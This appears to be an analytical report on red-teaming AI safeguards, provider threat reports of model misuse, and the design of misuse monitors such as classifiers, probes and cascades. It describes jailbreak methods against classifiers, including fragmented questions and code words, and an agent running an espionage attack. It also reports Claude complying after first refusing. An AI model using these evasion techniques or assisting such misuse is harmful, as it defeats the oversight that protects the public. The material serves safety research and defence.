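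As a precaution, OpenAI drew half the prompts in each fixed test from an attacking program that it had not used to train Astra. It also ran adaptive attackers that could respond to the model over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on the adaptive test too, so some of the improvement is probably real, even if the difference between 91.5% and 59% is a poor measure of it.

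A fixed list of attacks is still useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old vulnerability, and OpenAI used one this way before releasing Astra. It also gives a fair idea of how well a model will resist people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, who may well be most of the people who try to jailbreak it.

### Thousands of hours of red teaming

Skilled attackers may also need a long time to find a way past a safeguard. The best-known attempt to give them that time is Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes these filters, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. Outside red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past an early version, and Anthropic offered a reward for success.

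The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single technique that would make the protected model answer ten forbidden questions in about as much detail as an unprotected one. Nobody found one. A program graded each answer by comparing it with a list of topics a full answer should cover, and the answer had to include at least a set number of them.

The standard is strict because someone trying to build a weapon would have to ask many questions and get useful answers to most of them. OpenAI argues similarly in its July 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that needing a new jailbreak for each turn would make the attack far more laborious. But as with FAR.AI's definition, partial successes didn't count, so a technique that worked on three of the ten questions would have been recorded as a failure.

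The early version also refused far too many harmless requests for Anthropic to use it in a product. The company built a more practical version and, for a week in February 2025, invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions. Four people got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The experts who failed in 3,000 hours and the public who succeeded in a week were attacking different versions of the classifiers, so it would be unfair to compare their results directly. But developers often have to loosen a safeguard after testing so that it doesn't annoy customers, and the earlier result doesn't apply to the looser version. AISI has also attacked the classifiers, and Xander Davies, who leads its red team, said in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that they found a number of attacks and worked with Anthropic to fix them. AISI, FAR.AI and AISI's American counterpart,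 CAISI, have since red-teamed versions of the successor that Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

### How long an expert needs

Even if a safeguard will probably break, testers can measure how long it takes to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Finding one took 10 minutes of an expert's time for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

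The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". Two systems are weak evidence for a claim about generations. The two times also measure different things. In the 10 minutes, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the 7 hours went into inventing a new attack. Whoever discovered the public weakness may have spent hours on it too. If AISI had published its new jailbreak, the next attacker might have needed only minutes until the developer fixed the weakness.

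The safeguards may have improved by more than a factor of 40, though. Davies says attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. If his own team had become more skilled by the second test, it would have needed more than 7 hours with its earlier skills.

The time also depends heavily on what the attacker asks for and whose model it is. Davies gave these rough figures:

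| Comparison | Quicker break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models from different companies, same kind of attack | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

A company may report that its model's safeguards against biological misuse took 5 hours to break, when the same model gives other harmful help after 10 minutes of attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences and where they put it. More capable models were barely harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097).

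AISI has seen much less progress in safeguarding open-weight models, where attackers can switch off the extra filters and the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

Davies himself calls time to break "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. It is also getting harder to interpret as attacks become automated. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, expert hours measure only part of the effort, so testers also have to count queries and computing power.

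### What testers found in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the model's safeguards its strongest set. AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same jailbreak. It also describes an attack on another system, which refused to give a recipe for a lethal mixture until AISI's software had sent it thousands of prompts.

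AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round that OpenAI reported, often within hours. The jailbreaks apparently did little to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects more red teaming would find similar ones.

These times are not directly comparable with the 7 hours of 2025, because the 7 hours were for biological misuse, which companies defend most heavily, while the 2026 breaks were for cyber misuse. Davies put the time to break one model's safeguards in 2025 at around 10 minutes for requests outside biology, so six hours may well mean that safeguards have improved.

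AISI's testers also had information that a criminal wouldn't. For GPT-5.6, they could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, they had the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately whether a classifier had flagged them. An outsider would probably have needed longer to get past the safeguards without this access, which makes it less alarming when AISI's testers succeed and more reassuring when they fail.

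OpenAI searched for jailbreaks automatically too, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. It tested the best jailbreak it found by measuring how many computer security problems the model could solve on a benchmark called CyberGym. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0%, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The 0% shows that the repair worked against this attack. Like any fixed test, it is weaker evidence about other attacks, and AISI repeatedly succeeded in attacking the same family of models.

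FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month. The two results are compatible, because FAR.AI mostly tried random combinations of public techniques, while AISI's experts invented new attacks on the cyber safeguards and could see how those safeguards reacted. A reader who knew only FAR.AI's result would have overestimated the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, were better. Four private red-teaming firms attacked its safeguards, with feedback on which layer had blocked them, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria required an attack to unlock behaviour that the company's policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and the company added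 fixes for them. In these searches, testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which the company says gave them a significant advantage.

The firms' failure is stronger evidence than a perfect score on old prompts, since the firms combined human experts with automated methods and had attacked earlier OpenAI models. But OpenAI chose the firms and set the criteria, and the card doesn't say how many hours they spent on jailbreaks. Its account of jailbreak testing also doesn't mention an attempt by AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. Until a team with that record has tried and failed, it's hard to know how much of the difference in results comes from the model.

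### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, testing can't certify a safeguard as safe. AISI had broken every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Nasr and colleagues broke or badly weakened all 12 defences they tested, and concluded that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". On this view, a safeguard has survived so far only because nobody has attacked it hard enough.

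No test could refute that last claim. If the next team also failed to break Astra, a sceptic could still say that the team hadn't tried hard enough. Breaking a safeguard in a test also doesn't necessarily mean that someone could cause harm in the real world. AISI notes that its measure of success doesn't capture whether the model's answers were accurate, or whether a novice could use them.

On the other reading, a safeguard is meant to make attacks slow and difficult, and tests can measure how well it does so. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. AISI argues that even a temporary obstacle is valuable. Because building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, dangerous abilities will eventually become available without safeguards. If the most capable models are well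 defended until then, governments and companies have time to prepare. AISI says some people call this period an "adaptation buffer".

The weakness of this reading is that one person can pay for a jailbreak and share it with thousands. The cost also deters only attackers who can't afford it. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol costs more than $14,200, which would stop most hobbyists but be trivial for an intelligence agency. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence attackers can break with a day of computing on a cluster of processors shouldn't count as secure in the way that good encryption does.

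These two readings are compatible, since an attack can be possible and still take a lot of effort, but they suit different decisions. The sceptical one should guide decisions in which a single successful attack would be disastrous. If a model could give a terrorist group decisive help with a biological weapon, a safeguard that takes 7 hours to break doesn't justify offering that ability to the public, and the developer should restrict it to vetted users or withhold it. The sceptical reading should also guide decisions about publishing weights, because the developer can't repair the safeguards afterwards. A business that connects an agent to its bank account should assume that some injection will eventually work, and limit how much money the agent can move.

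Treating a test result as a measure of how much effort an attack takes is more useful for choosing between imperfect options. A developer can use that measure to decide whether a new filter is worth the harmless requests it blocks, or which kinds of misuse need more work to prevent. The developer can also use it to justify releasing a model whose likely misuse is fraud or petty hacking, where making each crime harder reduces the number of crimes.

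A safeguard that makes attacks slow and laborious is more useful when the provider monitors traffic. An attacker who needs seven hours and thousands of prompts gives the provider many chances to notice and close the account, a risk that most red-team exercises don't include. If the provider isn't monitoring, or the attacker can open another account, the safeguard only delays the attacker.

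## What counts as misuse, and what has been found

A provider has to decide what counts as misuse before it can look for attackers in its traffic. Misuse includes more than plainly harmful requests, since many of the people AI companies have caught asked for things that would look ordinary coming from anyone else, such as a price quote or role-play.

### Request, purpose, contribution and result

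Misuse here means using a model for a harmful purpose. To judge a case, an investigator has to work out what the user asked for, what they wanted it for, what the model added and what happened in the end. A case can look alarming on one count and harmless on another. The table gives five examples, four from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and one, about Japan's prime minister, from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

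| Case | Request | Purpose | Model's contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese studio with over 20 dating apps | Role-play as a dating partner | Taking money from people who thought they were talking to humans | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks | At least 25,000 people talked to AI personas |
| A buyer at a Moscow design bureau | Price enquiries and tender documents | Getting round European trade controls | Research, drafting and office work | Unclear, though one order had apparently shipped |
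| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Flight software, often with its use concealed | Guided rockets and missiles | The work of a small programming team | A test launch apparently failed |
| A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | Software engineering | Monitoring about 25 million SIM cards while avoiding court-order rules | Most of the engineering | The platform runs without Claude, so a ban didn't stop it |
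| A covert campaign against Japan's prime minister | A plan for the campaign | Covert political influence | None, because ChatGPT refused | The campaign apparently went ahead anyway |

Nobody could have spotted the dating fraud from a single conversation. The studio's instructions to the model read like those for any companion app, and hired people handled the video calls that would have exposed the fraud. The Moscow buyer's requests were just as ordinary. Their purpose became clear because the buyer also had Claude write briefings to a director, which openly described the scheme as a way to evade the controls.

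The outcome is an equally unreliable guide to whether something is misuse. If misuse required actual harm, the Yemeni engineers' use of Claude would not count, because their rocket failed. Yet within hours of the test, they asked Claude why it had failed. A campaign against a politician can also do harm without any contribution from the model.

Whether someone misused a model therefore depends mostly on their purpose, which a provider can't observe. Providers rely on written usage policies instead. These also contain rules that have little to do with harm, such as bans on customers in certain countries, so a banned user has not necessarily misused a model in the sense used here.

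### The penetration tester and the burglar

Suppose two people ask a model for the same program to find weaknesses in a company's login page. One is a penetration tester the company has hired, and the other wants to steal its customer records. The model may give them identical code. Only the tester has the company's permission, which depends on a contract the model has no access to.

Code like this is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful applications. Scale's graders avoid the problem by ignoring what users claim about themselves, but a provider that wants to serve real testers needs some way to tell them from attackers.

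Proof that someone does honest security work doesn't rule out misuse, because the same person may also attack companies. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. This attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

Evidence from outside the conversation sometimes helps identify who is behind an account. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts whose users were developing tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. It linked the users to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups.

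### Biological research with an unknown purpose

In biology, even knowing who a user is may not reveal their purpose. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries, and says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

In one case, someone had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The project was about the genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The applicant proposed to confirm that removing one such gene weakens the virus. This knowledge could help someone make a vaccine, but it could also help someone preserve or strengthen the virus. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the work because it focused on weakening the virus.

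The case looked suspicious partly because the applicant reached Claude through a reseller that hid its customers' locations and used a randomly generated email address. But Anthropic doesn't offer its service in some countries, so scientists there have to hide to use Claude for any purpose. Concealment is therefore weaker evidence of bad intent than it would be if everybody could sign up openly.

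Another researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a program to design new toxins from them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, though the catalogue also covered toxins that paralyse. The classifier rarely intervened, because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these compounds were new. The company eventually banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, so the ban did not settle what the toxins were for.

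The evidence is stronger in a case about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. A grant application proposed making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The application made the research seem civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests. The evidence is still not conclusive, because military institutes also work on protecting people from disease, and the same experiments could help develop vaccines.

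The user may not know the purpose of the work either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If one of them had used a chatbot, questioning her would not have revealed that her employer was developing weapons, because she did not know it herself.

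Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers rely on this ambiguity, and that openly stated malice is often a sign of an amateur. This is plausible, but it means that a harmless explanation can't clear a scientist. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of what it calls adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so working for such an institution is weak evidence of misuse by itself. On the published evidence, the venom and smallpox-family cases are better described as worrying use than as misuse. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such work, and that only users the company has reason to trust should get the most advanced biological help.

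### Uplift

How much harm a user intends is a separate question from how much the model helps. Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it. Anthropic assesses uplift by asking how much AI increased an attacker's speed, scale and depth. These assessments are informed guesses, because nobody can observe the same attacker working without AI.

The amount someone uses a model is a poor guide to how much it helps them. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers had confined this work to two weaker models, and the company judged that they gave mainly clerical help. A French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for a political cause) got far more help from Claude. Working alone, this person attacked 42 organisations, broke into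 at least 14, and built a search engine that exposed the personal details of people connected to a political movement. Anthropic thinks campaigns of this kind would previously have required a team.

The estimate also depends on whether "without" means without any AI or only without Claude. When Claude refused sensitive requests from the platform behind the chikungunya application, the platform's developer arranged for a competitor's model to answer them. If that model was as good, AI gave the researchers substantial uplift, but Claude's availability made little difference to them.

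### What the three companies report

Anthropic groups the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation campaigns by rival developers. In several areas, AI mostly replaced staff. For example, a Chinese office that tracked religious groups used it to produce thousands of investigations a month, which had once required several teams of analysts.

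Producing more content did not guarantee an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified got little visible response. The operations that reached the most real people used state broadcasters, which already had audiences.

OpenAI came to a similar view in its February 2026 report. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, which OpenAI attributes mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The report also covers scams, which tend to follow the same steps of making contact, stirring up emotion and extracting money. One network, probably in Cambodia, aimed a fake dating agency at young Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write seductive messages, analyse their accounts and translate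 between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped two influence operations, one from Russia (described below) and one from Iran. The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models did not generate all of the published material.

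Google's analysts have the advantage of investigating break-ins as well as monitoring Gemini. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers most often use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. It also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one bypassed the second step of a two-step login, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google may have found it before anyone used it.

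Google doesn't think Gemini was involved. It inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and a made-up severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence for Google's other claim, that a model helped discover the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code.

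*From Prompting to Autonomy*, a later report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), the report's main finding is that attackers have moved from basic prompting to more autonomous use of AI during real attacks, which leaves defenders less time to respond. Attackers are also stealing access to paid AI services.

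Anthropic and Google both describe a shift towards agents, while OpenAI's two reports deal mostly with scams and propaganda. The difference could reflect who uses each product, or what each company's investigators look for. The companies also exchange leads, so their findings are not fully independent. For example, Anthropic found an influence operation in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI.

### GTG-1002

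Anthropic gives the groups it tracks labels beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". In November 2025, the company reported an espionage campaign by GTG-1002 that it suspected a state had sponsored. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) says that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

Earlier attackers had mostly asked a model for advice or code and then done the break-in themselves. GTG-1002 connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to freely available penetration testing tools and had it carry out the attack. The agent worked through the stages of a break-in, from scouting the target to taking the data. It ran commands, analyzed the results, and decided what to do next and which data to collect.

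Guru and colleagues count 30 techniques in the campaign, but dozens of attackers they consider medium-risk used about as many. The group was exceptional in how it linked those techniques. An investigator who looked only at its tools might have mistaken it for a penetration tester or a fairly ordinary criminal.

### GTG-20006

GTG-20006 spied mainly on Ukrainian and other European governments and on makers of military drones. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations. It considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and says this assessment fits public reporting that links the group to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard.

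Security companies usually slow such groups down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces the attackers to build new tools. GTG-20006 automated this work with AI agents that tested its tools against security products and rewrote any that were detected until they passed unnoticed. Other agents set up the websites and sent the deceptive emails used to reach victims. The human operators mainly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions.

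The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It took over WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations from them, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi operators to reach travellers. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

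If Anthropic is right about who the group is, the group could already do most of this, and Claude mainly saved it time and labour. Anthropic argues that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round new detections faster than defenders can produce them. Microsoft's own report on the hotel attacks, published in July 2026, supports Anthropic's account of the attacks, but Anthropic holds the conversations that show what Claude contributed.

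### The fake research centre

By contrast, the Russian operation that OpenAI stopped in October 2026 had a large result, but the model contributed little to it. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports for it, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians. The aim was largely to damage Ukraine's reputation.

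The operators also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters (WXXI News, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. It had not rated any earlier operation so highly.

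The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They made some of their fake material with AI, but this was a minority of the work. Taking ChatGPT away would probably have slowed their paperwork and left most of the deception intact. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told WXXI News that using ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught.

The internal reports are also unreliable evidence of the operation's success. In some of them, the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and they even asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim, according to CNA. OpenAI could not confirm all of the claims. The Peruvian event and the Polish reaction are better supported because there is public evidence of them.

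### The 832 banned accounts

Case studies can't show which kinds of misuse are common. Guru and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose this subset of the accounts banned in that period because there was enough detail about what each user had done.

For each account, they took a summary of the activity, picked out the techniques it described, and matched these to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers break into ordinary computer systems. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques. Most users were preparing attacks. For example, 560 of the 832 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to another inside a network after breaking in.

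Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these three parts, whereas traditional formulas multiply such factors because an attack that lacks one of them will fail. If each part ran from 0 to 1, a beginner who accidentally created dangerous malware while playing with a coding agent might score 0 for threat and 0.9 for each of the others. Multiplying would give 0, but adding gives 1.8 out of 3, so the case still gets an investigator's attention. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is and can't serve as the probability of a successful attack.

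The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe that attackers are using AI for riskier work, but they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. In principle, better detection could explain all of it. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers are active in each half of the year. In the first half, the provider catches and bans a fifth of each group, which is 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers, so 33% of the banned accounts are higher-risk. In the second half, it gets better at spotting serious intrusions and catches half of the higher-risk attackers (250) but still only a fifth of the low-risk ones (200). The higher-risk share rises to 56% even though the attackers' behaviour hasn't changed.

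Guru and colleagues point out that requests for help looking up accounts inside a victim's network became more common, while requests for help developing malware and writing deceptive emails became less common. But better detection of live break-ins would produce the same pattern. A real increase is still likely, since models improved during the year and Google's investigators describe a similar trend, but these figures can't show how large it was.

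Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Skill is part of the risk score, so the researchers removed it before comparing it with the rest of the score, and found a correlation of 0.28. Skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques a user tried had a similar correlation, 0.27. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of risk. The 54 users who did it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all users.

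The way the accounts were chosen could make skill look less important than it is. Clumsy users who pose little danger may never attract an investigation, and the most skilful and dangerous may escape one. Leaving out both groups makes any link between skill and danger look weaker than it is among attackers in general. The result is most useful as a warning to investigators that they can't dismiss an account because its owner seems inexperienced.

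ATT&CK also has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack by itself, which is what distinguished GTG-1002, the case that got the maximum score of 100. Anthropic is discussing changes to the catalogue with MITRE.

### How much a threat report proves

One well-documented case can show that a kind of misuse happens, just as one successful jailbreak can show that a safeguard can fail, but it can't show how common the misuse is. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse". AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations in the September 2026 report, but few of the 832 users went beyond preparation. Some of this difference may be due to time rather than selection, since the two periods overlap by only a few months, but someone who read only the case studies would get an exaggerated idea of the typical attacker.

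Few totals are available. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a count of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, but the total number of networks is unknown, so nobody can tell whether this is most of them or very few. Lists of misuse also leave out harmless use, so a list of scams can't show ChatGPT's net effect on scams. OpenAI has claimed that ChatGPT flags more scams than it fuels, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

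Outsiders can check some of what the companies report. They can look up a fake news site or a social media post, and journalists and researchers had already exposed some of the people in Anthropic's cases. But only the provider has the conversations, so its account of who asked for what, and how much the model helped, is very hard to verify. The provider's own sources may also be unreliable. OpenAI estimated that the Cambodian dating scam was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, based mainly on what the scammers typed, but says it could not verify their claims.

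The companies also have interests in what they publish. Anthropic's biology cases support its argument for restricting access, and it accuses competitors in its distillation cases. But it also includes unflattering details that a company concerned only with its image would probably have left out. Claude wrote much of the code that the chikungunya platform used to send refused requests elsewhere, and in one Chinese surveillance case Claude refused a request, then complied when the user tried again.

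Providers give practical reasons for publishing case studies. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services, and wants to help other developers recognise the same patterns and governments see new threats earlier. It can sometimes observe an influence operation while the operators are still building it, before social media companies have anything to find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers seldom use only one platform and do not always use only one model, so a provider may see only part of what they do. Unlike a percentage, a detailed case gives other companies something to search for in their own records, such as a web address or a habit of phrasing.

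## Detecting misuse in a single exchange

A large provider handles too many conversations for people to read, so it uses monitors to pick out the few that need attention. The simplest monitors judge a single exchange, which consists of a user's message, anything that came before it, and the model's reply. Detecting harm spread over many messages or accounts requires other methods. When a monitor flags an exchange, the provider can block the reply or pass the exchange to an analyst. The acceptable error rate differs between these two uses, because a wrongly blocked reply annoys one customer, while a wrong alert takes up an analyst's time and may lead to an innocent user losing their account.

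### What the detectors read

Many monitors are text classifiers. A developer makes one by training a small language model on labelled examples to sort text into harmful and harmless. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it.

An input classifier sees only the prompt, and an output classifier sees only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe two kinds of attack that exploited this limitation in an earlier pair of classifiers. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a harmful question through a harmless text and told the model to put them together, so the input classifier received the question only in fragments. In the other, the attacker had the model use code words in its reply, such as calling chemical ingredients food flavourings, which the output classifier couldn't interpret. These attacks tend to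 make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt.

A provider can also use an ordinary language model as a detector, giving it written instructions that describe what to look for and asking whether the text matches. The provider can change the rules just by rewriting the instructions, but running a second model over all traffic is expensive. In the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues say this could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. They also tried eight alternatives to their instructions, and none reduced both missed attacks and false flags.

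A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. At each layer, the model produces a list of these numbers for every token. The simplest linear probe turns each list into a score and averages the scores:

f(S) = (1/n) × (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ)

Here S is a text of n tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, and w is a list of weights of the same length. To calculate w · xⱼ, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Developers train the probe by adjusting w on labelled texts until the harmful ones score higher than the harmless ones. In use, the probe flags any text whose score exceeds a threshold.

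Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion per token. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates, so a provider would be wise to check them after each update.

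Averaging can also hide a harmful request in a long input. Suppose the request takes up 20 tokens that score +5 each, and every other token scores −0.5. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (20 × 5 − 80 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.6. If somebody pastes the same request into a text of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to about −0.49, almost the same as the −0.5 for a text with no harmful request.

A probe can avoid this dilution by using the highest token score instead of the average. But the longer the text, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score high. A compromise is to average the scores over a short window that slides along the text and use the highest of those averages.

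### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so the share of flags that are right is

95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

This is the problem that the fraud classifier for the email assistant had, but far worse, because harmful exchanges are much rarer here.

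Now suppose a second detector checks only the flagged exchanges, and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. About 86 true flags and 100 false ones remain:

85.5 / (85.5 + 100) ≈ 46%

An analyst could read the remaining exchanges in a day or two, but the provider misses between 14 and 15 of the 100 harmful exchanges, up from 5.

These figures depend on the number of harmful exchanges, which nobody knows in practice. If there were only 10, the same two detectors would leave about 9 true flags and 100 false ones, so only 8% of the flags would be right. The calculation also assumes that the detectors make errors at the same rate in live traffic as in testing.

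The assumption most likely to fail is that the second detector removes 99% of the first one's false flags. The first detector flagged these exchanges because they resemble attacks, as a security tester's questions do, so they are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traffic might wrongly flag 20% of them, leaving about 2,000 false flags. Only 4% of all remaining flags would then be correct.

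There is some evidence that monitors tend to miss the same harmful requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested 21 pairs of monitors and found that 15 pairs did so more often than they would if their failures were independent. This finding is about missed attacks rather than false flags, but it is still a reason to measure the second stage on exchanges that the first stage has flagged.

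Finally, the calculation assumes that the monitor checks each exchange once. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% false positive rate per check becomes about 40% over ten independent checks (1 − 0.95^10). A monitor may check an agent many times during one task, so the provider needs to know how many harmless tasks the monitor would interrupt.

Researchers often report a single number, AUROC, that hides these problems. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Gao used a probe to predict whether a small agent would obey a prompt injection, with an AUROC of 0.92. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. The sample is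 small, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, but it shows that a probe can rank cases well overall and still be useless at the threshold an operator needs.

The 3/n rule for runs of failed attacks also limits how strict a threshold an operator can justify. According to Gao, the operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%. For the 0.1% in the example above, the operator needs about 3,000, and the cases must resemble the traffic the monitor will screen.

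### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The two-stage calculation used the second detector to remove false flags. A cascade, as this arrangement is called, also saves money, because the expensive detector reads only a small part of the traffic. The version that Kramár and colleagues studied has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, for the probe's score:

- At τ₁ or below, the system treats the input as harmless.
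- Between τ₁ and τ₂, it asks a language model and accepts the answer.
- At τ₂ or above, it treats the input as harmful without asking.

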